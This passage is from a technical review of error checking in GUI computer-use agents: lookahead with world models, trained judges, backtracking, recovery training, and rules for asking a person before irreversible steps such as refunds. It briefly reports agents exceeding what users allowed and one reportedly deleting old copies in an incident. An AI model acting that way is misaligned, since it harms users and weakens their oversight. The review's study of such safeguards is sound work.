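| True screens, one step | 43.1% | 57.5% | 70.7% |
| True screens, two steps | 45.6% | 57.7% | 70.1% |
| True screens, three steps | 47.5% | 58.0% | 72.3% |

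None of the gains from true screens was statistically significant. The tutorials helped much more. Without them, the same three models completed 32.5%, 47.4% and 65.1% of tasks, and the tutorials raised those rates by between 6 and 14 percentage points. With the smallest model, adding R-WoM's predictions removed about half of the tutorials' benefit.

This result makes sense for common software, where a tutorial already explains what a button does and the agent has less need to press it to find out. Results were more mixed on 169 tasks in scientific programs. In Celestia, an astronomy program, looking ahead two steps with true screens raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 41.4% to 54.5%. One task was to travel to Neptune within five steps, and the tutorial gave three ways to do it. Without lookahead, the agent tried the first, which didn't work, and ran out of steps. With lookahead, it tried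 all three on copies, saw that only the right-click menu worked, and finished in four steps.

But in Lean, a program for writing mathematical proofs, the same lookahead lowered that model's success rate from 28.2% to 16.7%. The results for Lean and Celestia are imprecise because they come from only 26 and 33 tasks. Still, an overall average near zero can evidently hide cases where lookahead helps a lot and others where it hurts.

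### Why the true future helped so little

The Oregon State researchers used Gemini 3.8 Flash to label 2,116 failed runs in which the judge had seen true screens. The most common problem was misjudging whether the task was finished. The judge would see a screen where work remained, decide that everything was done, and choose the action that ended the run. The second most common problem was failing to recognise progress, as when a judge kept choosing an action that the screenshots showed wasn't working. In one case, the judge accepted a code editor's workspace as correct even though it contained folders the user hadn't asked for.

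This agrees with the tree-search experiments by Koh and colleagues, where search did better when the benchmark's own success check replaced the model's judgment. In both studies, agents had good options but often failed to recognise them.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found similar problems outside GUIs. They gave nine models a perfect simulator for simple games, navigation and robot-arm tasks, and let each model decide when to use it. With the simulator available, six models scored 4 to 8 points lower on average than without it, one scored the same, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored a point or two higher. Scores fell further when the models had to simulate before every action. The models often replanned after each simulation without making progress.

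Runs with more simulator calls also succeeded less often. The simulator may not have caused the failures, since a confused agent on a hard task will probably call it more often.

GPT-5's results are a little more encouraging in games where a bad move can make winning impossible. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% in FrozenLake, where the player must cross a grid without falling through the ice, and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, where a badly pushed box can get stuck permanently. It used the simulator in only a minority of those runs. Stronger models may be better at choosing when to look ahead, but two games are limited evidence for this.

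The Oregon State agents all used Qwen models, and their judges had not been trained to compare possible futures. A stronger or better-trained judge might get much more from the same screenshots. The study also looked no more than three steps ahead. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gained about seven points by choosing among ten complete runs, where the judge could see how each run ended. Their agent and models were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the ending of a run may be easier to judge than its next few steps. The Oregon State results therefore don't rule out a benefit from rolling out whole plans, which is what Savarese and colleagues had in mind.

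### What predictions add to a trained judge

Tang and colleagues, in a study from Amazon Web Services, trained the judge and then asked whether it still needed predictions. They define the decision value of a world model as

$DV = M(\text{judge with predictions}) - M(\text{judge without predictions})$

where $M$ is any measure of how well the agent chooses. The two judges must have the same training and the same candidates to choose from, so that the predictions are the only difference. Most reported gains for world models don't meet this condition.

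The first judges had no special training. On 3,000 decisions from AndroidControl, a collection of recorded Android phone tasks, a small model proposed up to three actions and Code2World predicted the result of each. A choice counted as correct if it matched the recorded action. The small model's first choice was correct 43.8% of the time. When it judged the predictions itself, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. With the same predictions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised accuracy by 1.7 points and Claude Opus 4.8 by 2.5. Giving Opus the predicted screens as plain text or as a list of screen elements, instead of code, cut its gain to 1.2 points.

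The 2.5-point gain was the net result of many changes, some helpful and some harmful. Opus replaced the first choice 797 times, and 366 of those changes affected whether the action was correct. The published figures imply that about 220 helped and 146 hurt. Tang and colleagues looked for a signal that could distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones before the agent acted, such as the world model's confidence in its own prediction. None was reliably much better than chance. In one example, the world model predicted different screens for two clicks that would have had the same effect, so the clicks received different scores.

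They then trained a judge called Direct Action Ranking, or DAR, which never sees a predicted screen. It reads the task, the current screen and one candidate action, and gives the action a score $e_k$. Its training combines two penalties:

$L = L_{\text{rank}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{match}}$

The first term teaches DAR to score the recorded action above the other candidates for the same screen. If there is only one matching candidate, $m$, it equals

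$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log \frac{\exp(e_m)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$

which is small when the matching action's score is well above the rest. The second term asks whether each candidate is correct by itself, which also teaches the judge something when every proposal is wrong. The full training set contained 26,365 recorded decisions.

DAR chose the recorded action 50.1% of the time. The best possible score was 56.1%, because none of the proposals was correct in the remaining cases. To measure the value of prediction, Tang and colleagues trained a second version of DAR in the same way but also gave it Code2World's predicted screens. They compared the two versions by the probability that a randomly chosen correct action scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability was 0.957 for DAR and 0.775 for the proposing model's own confidence. Adding the predicted screens changed DAR's probability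 by -0.0003 on one set of candidates and +0.0005 on another.

I think this is less surprising than it looks.

A predicted screen is computed from the task, the current screen and the proposed action, and the judge already has all three. The world model can add general knowledge about how apps behave, but a judge trained on thousands of recorded decisions has probably learned much of that too. A real trial, by contrast, returns new information from the server or the disk.

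Tang and colleagues also ran DAR on all 116 AndroidWorld tasks, using three models to propose actions, without further training. In the table, the "separate judge" and "self-judged" columns both use Code2World's predictions.

| Model proposing actions | First choice | Separate judge | Self-judged | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick | 18.1% | 25.3% | 23.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% | 35.3% |
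| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.8% | 42.2% | 40.8% | 46.6% |

DAR beat the first choice by 16.4, 11.5 and 5.8 points, with the smallest gain for the strongest model. This is good evidence that a trained judge is useful. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a fair test of prediction, because DAR was trained and the judges that used predictions weren't. They ran a fair test, with matched training, only on recorded decisions.

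That gap matters because the two kinds of test can give different results. When Tang and colleagues removed the second training penalty, DAR's ranking score fell only from 0.957 to 0.934, but its success on AndroidWorld fell by 6 points. Predictions could therefore affect how many tasks an agent completes without changing the ranking score.

DAR wasn't always ahead, either. On MiniWob, a set of small web tasks, a separately trained version of DAR completed 32.0% of tasks with Qwen3-VL-8B proposing actions, while a judge that used predictions completed 38.9%. With the larger Qwen3-VL-235B, DAR was ahead again, at 44.4% to 40.8%. Predictions did especially badly on 14 Korean-language apps that weren't in DAR's training data. Every judge that used predictions ranked actions less accurately there than the proposing model's confidence did, while DAR still ranked actions well.

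All the matched comparisons predicted only one step, so they may miss the cases where lookahead is most useful. In the Oregon State test, seeing one step of the true future barely helped without tutorials, but seeing two steps did help. However, Tang and colleagues' untrained judge did no better with two or three predicted steps than with one.

### Training agents to use predictions

If agents are bad at using predictions, training might fix it. Han and Qian tried this with WM-R1, a phone agent that learns entirely inside Code2World. Before acting, the agent can simulate an action, look at the predicted screen and choose a different action. Its reward depends on completing the task, keeping the run short and calling the world model no more often than in its other attempts at the same task.

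The 7-billion-parameter version completed 39.8% of AndroidWorld tasks. Its base model completed 22.4% without training or predictions, and 28.7% when it used Code2World's predictions without training on them. UI-R1, an agent of the same size trained by a similar method without a world model, completed 30.8%.

These gains are large, but they combine the effects of practising in a simulator and consulting it during a task. Practice alone could be very useful, because an agent in a simulated shop can refund the wrong customer hundreds of times without costing anyone money. This avoids the objection to letting GUI agents learn by trial and error.

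Yu and colleagues go further and don't predict the next screen when the agent acts. During training, their model learns to choose the right action and to predict a compact numerical summary of the next screen. An extra penalty discourages it from just repeating the current screen. After training, they remove the part that makes predictions and keep the part that scores actions. They report up to 40.6% higher success rates (in relative terms) and up to 98.9% less delay than with models that draw the next screen.

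An agent built this way judges actions directly, based on what it has learned from past consequences, much as DAR does. It doesn't look ahead in the ordinary sense. Together with WM-R1, this suggests that world models may be more useful for training agents than for checking each click, although neither result cleanly separates the two uses.

### Harm that the scores don't count

Several of these papers mention irreversible actions as a reason to use predictions. Yu and colleagues cite payments and account deletion, and Guan and colleagues cite deleted content. But the tests mostly count completed tasks or correct actions, so they don't show whether predictions prevent that kind of damage.

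Suppose two agents each complete 700 of 1,000 refund tasks. In the other 300, the first agent gets stuck on the review page and the second refunds the wrong customer. They would get the same score on a benchmark. A world model that made the second agent behave like the first would prevent 300 wrong refunds, but its decision value would be zero if $M$ were the success rate. Under the formula, $M$ could instead be the money lost or the number of wrong messages sent, but Tang and colleagues didn't measure either.

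The Oregon State researchers also suggest that an agent with more steps has less need to look ahead, because it can see the results of its actions and recover. That is reasonable when the mistake is opening the wrong menu, but not when it is making a payment that the agent can't get back. The small benefit they found may therefore understate how much lookahead helps just before an irreversible step.

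Prediction has its own risk, because simulations can be too optimistic. Huang and colleagues had a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, play 200 text adventure games. It solved none of them, but their original world model simulated success in 85. Their new training method cut that to 19. A simulator that leaves out obstacles makes a bad plan look good, and an agent that relies on it could press "Submit refund" with more confidence than if it had never looked ahead.

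## Checking single steps before and after they are taken

An agent with no spare machine and no reliable simulator can still check its work one step at a time. It can compare several possible actions before taking one, or act and then look at the result. Both take far less effort than trying out whole plans.

### Choosing among several proposals

GTA1, the agent that Savarese and colleagues built, does its checking before it acts. Each step goes like this:

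1. The planner produces $K$ proposals, eight by default. It generates them in parallel, so eight need not take much longer than one.
2. A judge compares the proposals with the user's request and the current screen, and picks one.
3. If the chosen proposal is a click, the grounding model finds its coordinates, and the agent carries it out.

The judge chooses before the grounding model runs, so it can catch only planning errors. It might select "open order 1043" over "open order 1034", but it cannot reject a click that lands one row too high.

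With o3 as planner and judge, eight proposals raised success on OSWorld from 41.3% to 43.4% with a limit of 50 steps, and from 43.4% to 45.2% with a limit of 100. Each gain is about seven of the 369 tasks. Doubling the step limit without a judge helped as much as adding the judge at 50 steps. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 helped far more, raising the same design's success from 53.1% to 61.0% on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the benchmark.

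The effect was larger for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small native agent. It scored higher with 32 proposals per step and a limit of 15 steps than with one proposal per step and a limit of 100. Extra proposals helped most with a limit of 50 steps. Savarese and colleagues think that 15 steps are too few for some tasks, while 100 leave the agent so many spare steps that better choices matter less.

The agent also failed two example tasks without sampling but completed them with it. In the first, UI-TARS had to find a flight from Dublin to Vienna, but the departure field was set to London Stansted. Without sampling, the agent failed several times to change the field, gave up, and scrolled through the wrong flights looking for the right one. With sampling, it kept editing the search until the details were correct. In the second, the agent had to put a shortcut to a website on the desktop. Without sampling,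 it couldn't find the menu entry, closed Chrome, and got stuck at a password prompt when it reopened the browser. In both cases, the judge seems to have helped mainly by keeping the agent from abandoning a workable plan after a few bad clicks.

### Weaker results in a later test

*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, an Oregon State study from November 2026, used the same design for its baseline, but with three proposals per step instead of eight. The table compares that baseline with agents that made only one proposal. It shows the share of OSWorld tasks completed within 50 steps, with and without tutorials.

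| Model | One proposal | Judge picks from three | One proposal, with tutorial | Judge picks from three, with tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.5% | 32.5% | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.9% | 47.4% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 65.1% | 68.2% | 71.0% |

Without tutorials, the judge had almost no effect. It lowered the score of two models and raised the third by 2.5 points, but repeated runs of the same setup often differed by a point or two. With a limit of 15 steps, its effect ranged from -0.6 to +1.3 points. This test isn't an exact replication of GTA1, and eight proposals might have done better than three. But the original gains were small too, so there is little reason to expect an untrained judge to help much on ordinary desktop tasks.

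The judge was more useful when the agent had a tutorial, and most of the benefit remained when only the planner had it. In that setup, the two larger models completed 55.4% and 70.9% of tasks. Giving the tutorial only to the judge helped much less, because the judge can't choose a good action that the planner hasn't proposed.

### A judge trained on real mistakes

GTA1's judge is a general model following instructions. A judge trained for the job may do better, as Direct Action Ranking did. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *GAIA*, describe another trained judge, built at Xiaomi. (An unrelated benchmark has the same name.)

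The judge's training data came from recorded phone tasks that pair each screen with a correct action. Two versions of UI-TARS proposed actions for those screens, and each proposal was labeled right if it matched the recording and wrong if it didn't. The judge therefore learned from mistakes that agents really make, while some earlier judges had learned from artificial ones, such as clicks at random points.

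The judge takes the task, the screenshot, the earlier actions and one proposed action, and estimates the probability that the proposed action is correct. The agent then takes the action with the highest probability out of eight proposals. Wang and colleagues first trained the judge on about 270,000 labelled actions, half of them wrong. They then collected about 80,000 more actions with the judge's help and trained it again.

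The judge assessed 83.2% of actions correctly after the first round and 83.6% after the second. On the GUI-Odyssey phone tasks, it raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's share of correct steps from 32.9% to 47.8%, and then to 50.2%. The closed commercial version of UI-TARS-1.5 started higher, at 43.8%, and gained only about 4 points.

These are large gains in step accuracy, but they come from tests on recordings. After a wrong choice, the test moves on to the next recorded screen as if the agent had chosen correctly. Because an error can't affect later steps, the results don't show whether the judge prevents cascades.

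Wang and colleagues also trained a judge that reasons before it answers, but it was right only 70.8% of the time. They conclude that quick, intuitive judgments work better. They may be right, but the reasoning judge had just 30,000 training examples, which alone could explain its lower accuracy.

If the judge rejects all eight proposals, the agent takes the first one anyway. This does little harm when the choice is between two menus, but the judge can't prevent an irreversible mistake when all eight proposals are to click "Submit refund" on the wrong order.

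### When more proposals stop helping

If the planner proposes the right action with probability $p$, and its proposals are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ proposals is right is

$1-(1-p)^K$

When each proposal has a probability $p$ of 50% of being right, three proposals include a right one 87.5% of the time, and eight almost always do. When $p$ is 2%, eight proposals include a right one only 15% of the time, and 32 do 48% of the time. More proposals therefore help most on steps where the model is undecided. When it has firmly misread something, extra proposals mostly repeat the mistake. The agent also needs a way to select the right action when it is among the proposals.

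Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, measured how quickly the benefit runs out. Their agent reads a page's HTML instead of a screenshot. At each step, it samples several actions and takes the most common one. They tested it on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks, and Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 longer tasks on real websites.

| Samples per step | WebArena-Lite | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens per task |
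|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, nearly all the benefit came from the first five samples, but voting made the agent steadily worse on Online-Mind2Web. Lee and colleagues suspect that samples describing the same action in different words split the vote, which lets a worse action win.

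A judge that reasons about the options fixed much of this. With five samples, it raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%, though it barely beat voting on WebArena-Lite. A vote among ten judges gave 44.6% and 30.7%, and a vote among twenty gave lower scores on both benchmarks.

The judge sometimes overruled the agent when the agent was right. In one case, nine out of ten samples agreed, the judge chose the tenth, and the run failed. Across 495 runs, the agent succeeded 46.9% of the time when the judge never overruled strong agreement, 36.6% when it did so once, and 29.6% when it did so more than once. Harder tasks, or longer runs with more chances to overrule, may explain some of this difference, but the pattern is consistent with the individual failures.

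Lee and colleagues therefore call the judge only when the samples disagree. One measure of agreement is the gap between the two most popular actions:

$\Delta = p_1 - p_2$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of samples that chose each of the two actions. If $\Delta$ is above a cutoff, the agent takes the more popular action, and otherwise the judge decides. This raised success on WebArena-Lite to 47.9% and used fewer tokens than voting. That result uses the cutoff that scored best on the same tasks, so 45.6%, the average over all the cutoffs tried, is a safer estimate.

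Agreement is only a rough guide to being right. Five samples from one model can all misread the same small digits.

### Errors that a one-step judge misses

Suppose the refund agent has the wrong order, 1034, open. At step 5, all eight proposals are some version of "click Refund", and none of them goes back to the list of orders, which is the right action. A judge that detects the wrong order number still has no better proposal to choose. Under the rule from Lee and colleagues, the judge wouldn't run, because the proposals agree.

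The judge had its best chance of catching the error at step 3, if one proposal contained 1034 and another contained 1043. Many errors are harder to catch. In the run Bu and colleagues recorded, where an agent saved a processor log to the wrong folder, the command looked reasonable when the agent typed it. A judge would have had to work out where the file would end up. The longer the error horizon, the less evidence a judge has when the agent makes the mistake, and by the time the evidence appears, the judge is evaluating a different choice.

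Savarese and colleagues accurately describe their method as exploring "short-term alternatives". It can lower the rate at which an agent makes new errors, but it does much less about earlier errors, which turn a single mistake into a cascade.

### Checking the result of an action

An agent that checks after acting has the next screen as evidence. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *BacktrackAgent*, describe a phone agent that works this way:

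1. It takes an action and gets the resulting page.
2. A simple rule checks that the action was valid and that the page changed.
3. A trained judge compares the pages before and after the action with the task.
4. If either check fails, the agent returns to the earlier page and a separate module proposes another action, with a record of what has already failed.
5. The agent repeats this until both checks pass or it reaches a set number of attempts.

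The table shows how the checks performed on Mobile3M, a collection of phone tasks, as a share of all actions.

| | Flagged as wrong | Accepted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Action was wrong | 8.48% | 10.98% |
| Action was right | 2.81% | 77.73% |

The checks caught 43.58% of wrong actions, and 75.12% of the actions they flagged were wrong. The agent corrected 28% of the wrong actions it caught, or about 12% of all its wrong actions. When it wrongly flagged a right action, it replaced that action with a wrong one 28% of the time. Wu and colleagues give a higher recovery rate, 38.93%, but that figure seems to include cases where the agent kept a right action after a false alarm.

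These modest repairs raised task success from 48.46% to 54.11%. Nearly all of the gain came from the trained judge, and the simple rule added little because a trained agent rarely makes invalid clicks.

In another version of the test, the judge was given the old page with a mark showing where the click would land, instead of the real result page. This is about the information available before an action. The gain in task success fell from 5.65 points to 0.7. So it is worth waiting for the result before judging an action, if the agent can risk taking it.

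In this test, the agent could always return to the previous page, because Mobile3M is a stored map of app pages and the agent only had to look up the earlier page, not undo anything. One of the example tasks is ordering a coffee, and on a live phone, going back a page would not cancel the order. The test measures how well the agent detects errors, but not whether it could recover from them on a live phone.

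### Going back one step or several

BacktrackAgent reconsiders only its latest action. That suits a click that opened the wrong menu. But if the refund agent detects on the review page that it selected the wrong order, returning to the previous screen only lets it choose the refund reason again, because it made the mistake several screens before that.

Lu and colleagues designed BEAP-Agent for this situation. One module writes a plan of subtasks, a second carries them out, and a third, the tracker, updates the plan after each action and decides whether to continue, stop or go back. To go back, the agent uses its history to work out clicks and keystrokes that should reverse its recent steps. The tracker then checks the screen. If the earlier state seems to be restored, the agent records the failed route and makes a new plan that avoids it. If not, it tries again to reverse the steps.

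In the refund example, BEAP-Agent could return from the review page to the list of orders. Going back worked best in Chrome, where more than 80% of attempts succeeded. Lu and colleagues think the browser's larger changes between screens make progress easier to follow.

After step 9, no sequence of clicks can bring the money back. The published procedure has no rule for this case, so the agent would keep looking for a way back until it ran out of steps, or the tracker would accept a screen that only looked like the old one. The second outcome is worse because, if the order page looks as it did before the refund, the agent could treat the refund as undone and carry on from there. WebOperator handles this better because it discards its earlier states after a destructive action.

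Removing the tracker cut BEAP-Agent's score on OSWorld by 4.6 points, while removing backtracking cut it by 1.9. Keeping an accurate list of what remains to be done apparently helps more than being able to retrace steps, at least for agents at this level.

### Training an agent to recover

Designers can also train the agent itself to recover, which removes the need for separate modules while it works. This requires examples of agents making mistakes and then putting them right. Recordings of people contain few of these, and people make different mistakes. The RoTS method from Bu and colleagues produces them by growing a tree of runs for each of 20,000 desktop tasks:

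1. An agent attempts the task four times from the same saved machine. Runs that begin with the same steps share a trunk and split where their actions differ.
2. A model judges which runs succeeded.
3. On the successful branches, the system looks for a fragile screen, where the agent often proposes a wrong action. It replays the run up to that screen and lets the agent continue, which brings out new mistakes.
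4. On the failed branches, another model locates the mistake, with the help of lessons from neighbouring branches, and writes advice for fixing it. The system replays the run into the mistake, and an agent with the advice tries to recover.
5. The system repeats steps 3 and 4 for 32 rounds, which gives 68 runs per task.

The fragility score of screen $i$ is

$f_i = (1-r_i) + c\sqrt{\dfrac{\ln(V_{p(i)}+1)}{V_i+1}}$

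where $r_i$ is the share of the agent's sampled actions there that a critic model judges correct. $V_i$ counts how often the system has already branched from that screen, $V_{p(i)}$ is the same count for the screen before it, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. The first part favours screens where the agent is likely to slip, and the second steers the search towards places it has neglected.

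Two critic models then remove mistakes from the steps that the new model learns to produce, but the mistakes stay in the history it reads. In the refund example, the model would read a history in which the agent opened order 1034 and learn to click "Orders" next, but it wouldn't learn to open order 1034.

Bu and colleagues compared four ways of generating the data, with similar computing budgets and 100,000 training steps each. The last column shows the share of tasks that the trained model completed in all four attempts.

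| Source of training runs | OSWorld tasks completed | Completed four times out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts only | 18.1% | 8.6% |
| + branching from fragile screens | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| + recovery from mistakes | 19.5% | 12.1% |
| + both | 21.4% | 14.1% |

Recovery runs improved consistency more than the average score, which makes sense if they mainly rescue runs that would otherwise fail through an occasional slip. The gain also depended on whose mistakes the examples contained. Adding examples of people correcting their own errors to a set of human recordings raised the OSWorld score from 15.3% to 16.1%. Using examples from RoTS instead raised it to 18.8%.

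The full training set has 800,000 steps, of which 10% involve recovery. In the smaller tests, raising the share to 30% cut the OSWorld score from 21.4% to 14.8%, which was worse than using no recovery examples. Even the final models sometimes reflect too much and waste steps, and training an agent to find mistakes can lead it to see them in correct work.

The larger final model, RoTS-32B, completed 47.4% of OSWorld tasks and 33.8% in all four attempts. OpenCUA-32B, an open model of the same size, completed 34.1% and 15.5%, respectively. The method depends on machines that the system can reset and replay. The agent learns to notice its mistakes sooner, but it still can't reverse a payment.

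### What checking costs

Checking steps takes time. Wang and colleagues' phone agent took 1.49 seconds per step with one proposal and 3.25 seconds with eight, including the judge's time. They attribute most of the delay to the extra proposals, but by their own timings the judge took 1.99 of the 3.25 seconds. BacktrackAgent's checks roughly doubled its time per step, from 1.00 to 1.94 seconds, excluding the app's response time.

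A check before an action also lengthens the gap between the screenshot and the click, which gives the screen more time to change.

False alarms are a more serious problem, and they get worse as agents improve. About 19% of BacktrackAgent's actions were wrong, so most of its alarms were real. If an agent erred on only 2% of its steps, and the checker caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates, about four in five alarms would be false. If the agent also repaired wrong actions and spoiled correct ones at BacktrackAgent's rates, checking would do more harm than good for any agent that errs on fewer than about 7% of its steps. These rates would surely change with a different agent, but a checker that helps a weak agent can still hurt a strong one.

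### A checker that helps a short task and harms a long one

Task length also matters if most of the risk lies in a few steps. Wei and colleagues argue that this is typical of GUI tasks, where many steps are routine.

Suppose a task has one risky step, choosing an order from a crowded list, which the agent gets wrong 30% of the time. It gets every other step right, so without checks it succeeds 70% of the time, however long the task is.

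Now add a check after every step. The checker catches 44% of wrong actions and wrongly flags 3.5% of right ones, which are close to BacktrackAgent's rates. Assume, generously, that the agent repairs every error the checker catches. Assume also that after a quarter of false alarms, the agent replaces a right action with a wrong one and the task fails. Each right action then carries a risk of $0.035 \times 0.25 = 0.00875$, or a little under 1%. Over $n$ steps, the chance of success is

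$(0.7 \times 0.99125 + 0.3 \times 0.44) \times 0.99125^{\,n-1}$

The first bracket covers the risky step, and the rest covers the routine ones.

| Steps in the task | No checks | Check after every step | Check only after the risky step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 70% | 75% | 83% |
| 20 | 70% | 70% | 83% |
| 60 | 70% | 49% | 83% |

The checker raises the score on the 12-step task by 5 points and lowers it on the 60-step task by 21. The checker has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer task, but no more errors to catch. Checking only the risky step works better at every length, if the agent can tell which step is risky.

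### Calling a stronger model only when needed

Wei and colleagues built a system that tries to find those steps. A small GUI model such as EvoCUA-8B does the routine work, and a larger one such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 takes over when either of two monitors raises an alarm. The monitors are small text classifiers that read the agent's recent reasoning and actions but not its screenshots, so running them at every step takes very little compute.

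When one monitor detects a stall in progress, the larger model takes over from the small one. The other monitor looks for milestones, points where the agent seems to have finished a meaningful part of the task. At each milestone, the larger model compares the current screen with the screen at the last approved milestone and reads what the agent did in between. It checks whether those steps advanced the task and whether the screen matches what the user wanted. If either check fails, it takes over.

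This approach cut costs by up to 74.6% and time by up to 45.8% compared with using the large model at every step, with similar success on OSWorld and WebArena. Checking at milestones worked better than checking at fixed intervals. The savings depend on how much of a task the small model can handle alone.

The milestone check is the one that could prevent the mistaken refund. Opening an order is a natural milestone, and a larger model that compared the page with the request would probably notice that the page showed order 1034, which was the wrong one. The agent could then click "Orders" and start again. But if the monitor doesn't treat opening the order as a milestone, the next obvious one is submitting the refund. Because the check runs after a milestone, the larger model would discover the mistake only after the shop had sent the money.

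## When to take an irreversible step, and when to ask first

Just before an irreversible step, an agent can go ahead, check further by itself, or ask a person. Asking isn't always the careful choice, because people have limited attention and a request can't prevent a mistake if nobody reads it.

### A rule for asking

Let $p$ be the chance that the next step is wrong and $L$ the loss if the agent takes it anyway. Let $d$ be the chance that the person catches the error, and $c$ the cost of asking, which is mostly the person's time. If the agent acts without asking, its expected loss is $pL$. If it asks, it pays $c$ every time, and the loss still occurs whenever the person misses the error:

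$c + p(1-d)L$

Asking is better when this is smaller than $pL$, which simplifies to

$p\,d\,L > c$

The rule assumes that an error does no harm once the person catches it, and that people never refuse a correct step. Both assumptions make asking look slightly better than it is.

Suppose the refund agent has a 2% chance of having the wrong order open, and a wrong refund would cost the shop $80. Asking an employee first takes 50 cents' worth of their time, and the employee catches 90% of errors.

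| Step | Chance of error | Loss | Value of asking ($pdL$) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: open the order | 2% | $0.10 | $0.002 | Act |
| 9: submit the refund | 2% | $80 | $1.44 | Ask |
| 12: send the email | 1% | $5 | $0.045 | Act |

The loss at step 3 is only 10 cents because the agent can go back to the list. The loss stays that small only if something catches the mistake before the payment, and here that check is the question at step 9. By step 12, the employee has already confirmed the order and the message is addressed to the right customer, so the remaining risk is mostly bad wording. If the message contained someone else's home address, the loss could be hundreds of dollars and the agent should ask again.

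The next table compares the points at which the agent could ask, assuming that the only possible error is opening the wrong order. That error leads to an $80 refund and a $5 loss from the misdirected email.

| When the agent asks | Cost of asking | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $0 | $1.70 | $1.70 |
| Before every step | $6.00 | Almost $0 | $6.00 |
| Only before step 9 | $0.50 | $0.17 | $0.67 |
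| Only before step 12 | $0.50 | $1.61 | $2.11 |

The burden of asking before every step far outweighs the benefit. Asking only before the last step is also worse than never asking, because by then the shop has already paid and asking can prevent only the email.

The agent should ask on the review page, just before step 9, when any evidence of a wrong click is on the screen and the money hasn't moved. Asking before step 3 would be too early. If the grounding model is about to click one row too high, the employee will approve "open order 1043" and the click will still open 1034.

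The same rule applies to checks the agent does alone. Rereading the order number takes almost no time, so it is nearly always worth doing before a payment. If rereading catches 70% of errors, it cuts the chance of a wrong refund from 2% to about 0.6%. Asking the employee is then worth 43 cents, slightly less than it costs, so the agent can submit the $80 refund without asking, but it should still ask about an $800 one.

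Of these numbers, $p$ is the hardest to estimate. An agent that has misread 1034 as 1043 is confident that it's right, and may misread the number again when it checks. The loss is easier to judge, since a refund button clearly moves money. This is a good reason to decide whether to ask first based on the type of action instead of the agent's confidence, as most products do.

### Arranging the work so that fewer steps need a question

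Designers can also change the numbers in the rule, and the easiest way is to reorder the work. OpenAI's current guide for developers recommends finishing the safe work first, asking immediately before the risky step, and grouping risky steps that are about to happen into one request. The refund agent could write the email before it submits the refund, then ask the employee to approve both at once. If she refuses, the preparation is wasted. The page may also change while the agent waits, so the agent needs a new screenshot after she approves.

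Filling in a form can send data before the agent clicks submit, because some sites save forms automatically. Google's sample instructions have the agent enter everything, including the recipient and amount of a payment, and stop before the final click. OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, so the agent has to ask before it types. OpenAI's rule is safer on sites that save automatically, but it interrupts people earlier and probably more often.

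Saving a message as a draft makes errors easier to catch, since a person can read exactly what will go out. But somebody then has to send it, so a customer may wait all weekend for an email the agent wrote on Friday.

Soft deletion reduces the loss instead. The software marks an item as deleted or moves it to a trash folder, and erases it only later. Version history does the same for edits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent can edit files inside a project without an automated safety check, partly because users can review those edits through version control. These methods take up storage and keep data that the user may have wanted gone. They also fail if the agent can delete the old copies, as one reportedly did in the September incident.

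A shop could hold each refund for ten minutes so that staff can cancel it, instead of relying on a compensating transaction such as recharging a customer it refunded by mistake. The hold would also delay every correct refund by ten minutes.

Narrow permissions cap the loss. For example, the shop might let the agent refund at most $100 per order, but that wouldn't prevent an $80 refund to the wrong person. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, had likewise seen agents do more than they asked while staying inside the workspace they had allowed. Tight limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic describes isolated environments as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

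Finally, if the shop offers a programming interface, the agent could use it instead of clicking. It can request a refund for order 1043 by number, which rules out a misplaced click. Some interfaces also have a dry-run mode, which reports what a request would do without doing it. The agent could compare the reported order, customer and amount with the employee's instructions, and send the real request if they match. This is close to the lookahead that GUI agents lack, and it relies on the shop's own software instead of a model's guess.

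The result of a dry run can still go out of date if a colleague changes the order before the real request. A planner that misreads the number will send the wrong one, just as it would have clicked the wrong row. The larger drawback is that someone has to build and maintain the connection, and many programs don't offer a dry run.

OpenAI recommends having GPT-6 Astra control the screen by writing code rather than through single clicks. A script can press several buttons in a row, including "Submit refund". OpenAI therefore advises developers to enforce permissions inside the tools that a script uses, where a permission check can stop the script partway through.

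### What current products ask about

The three companies' rules aren't fully comparable because OpenAI and Google publish guidance for developers who build their own agents, while Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes the company's own browser product.

| Action | OpenAI's guidance | Google's sample instructions | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a payment | Ask every time | Ask before the final click | Prohibited |
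| Sending a message | Ask every time | Ask before the final click | Depends on the permission mode |
| Deleting data permanently | Ask every time | No specific rule | Prohibited |
| Logging in to a site | The original request can be enough | Ask | Ask before entering sensitive information |
| Uploading a file | The original request can be enough | Ask before sharing with a third party | Depends on the permission mode |

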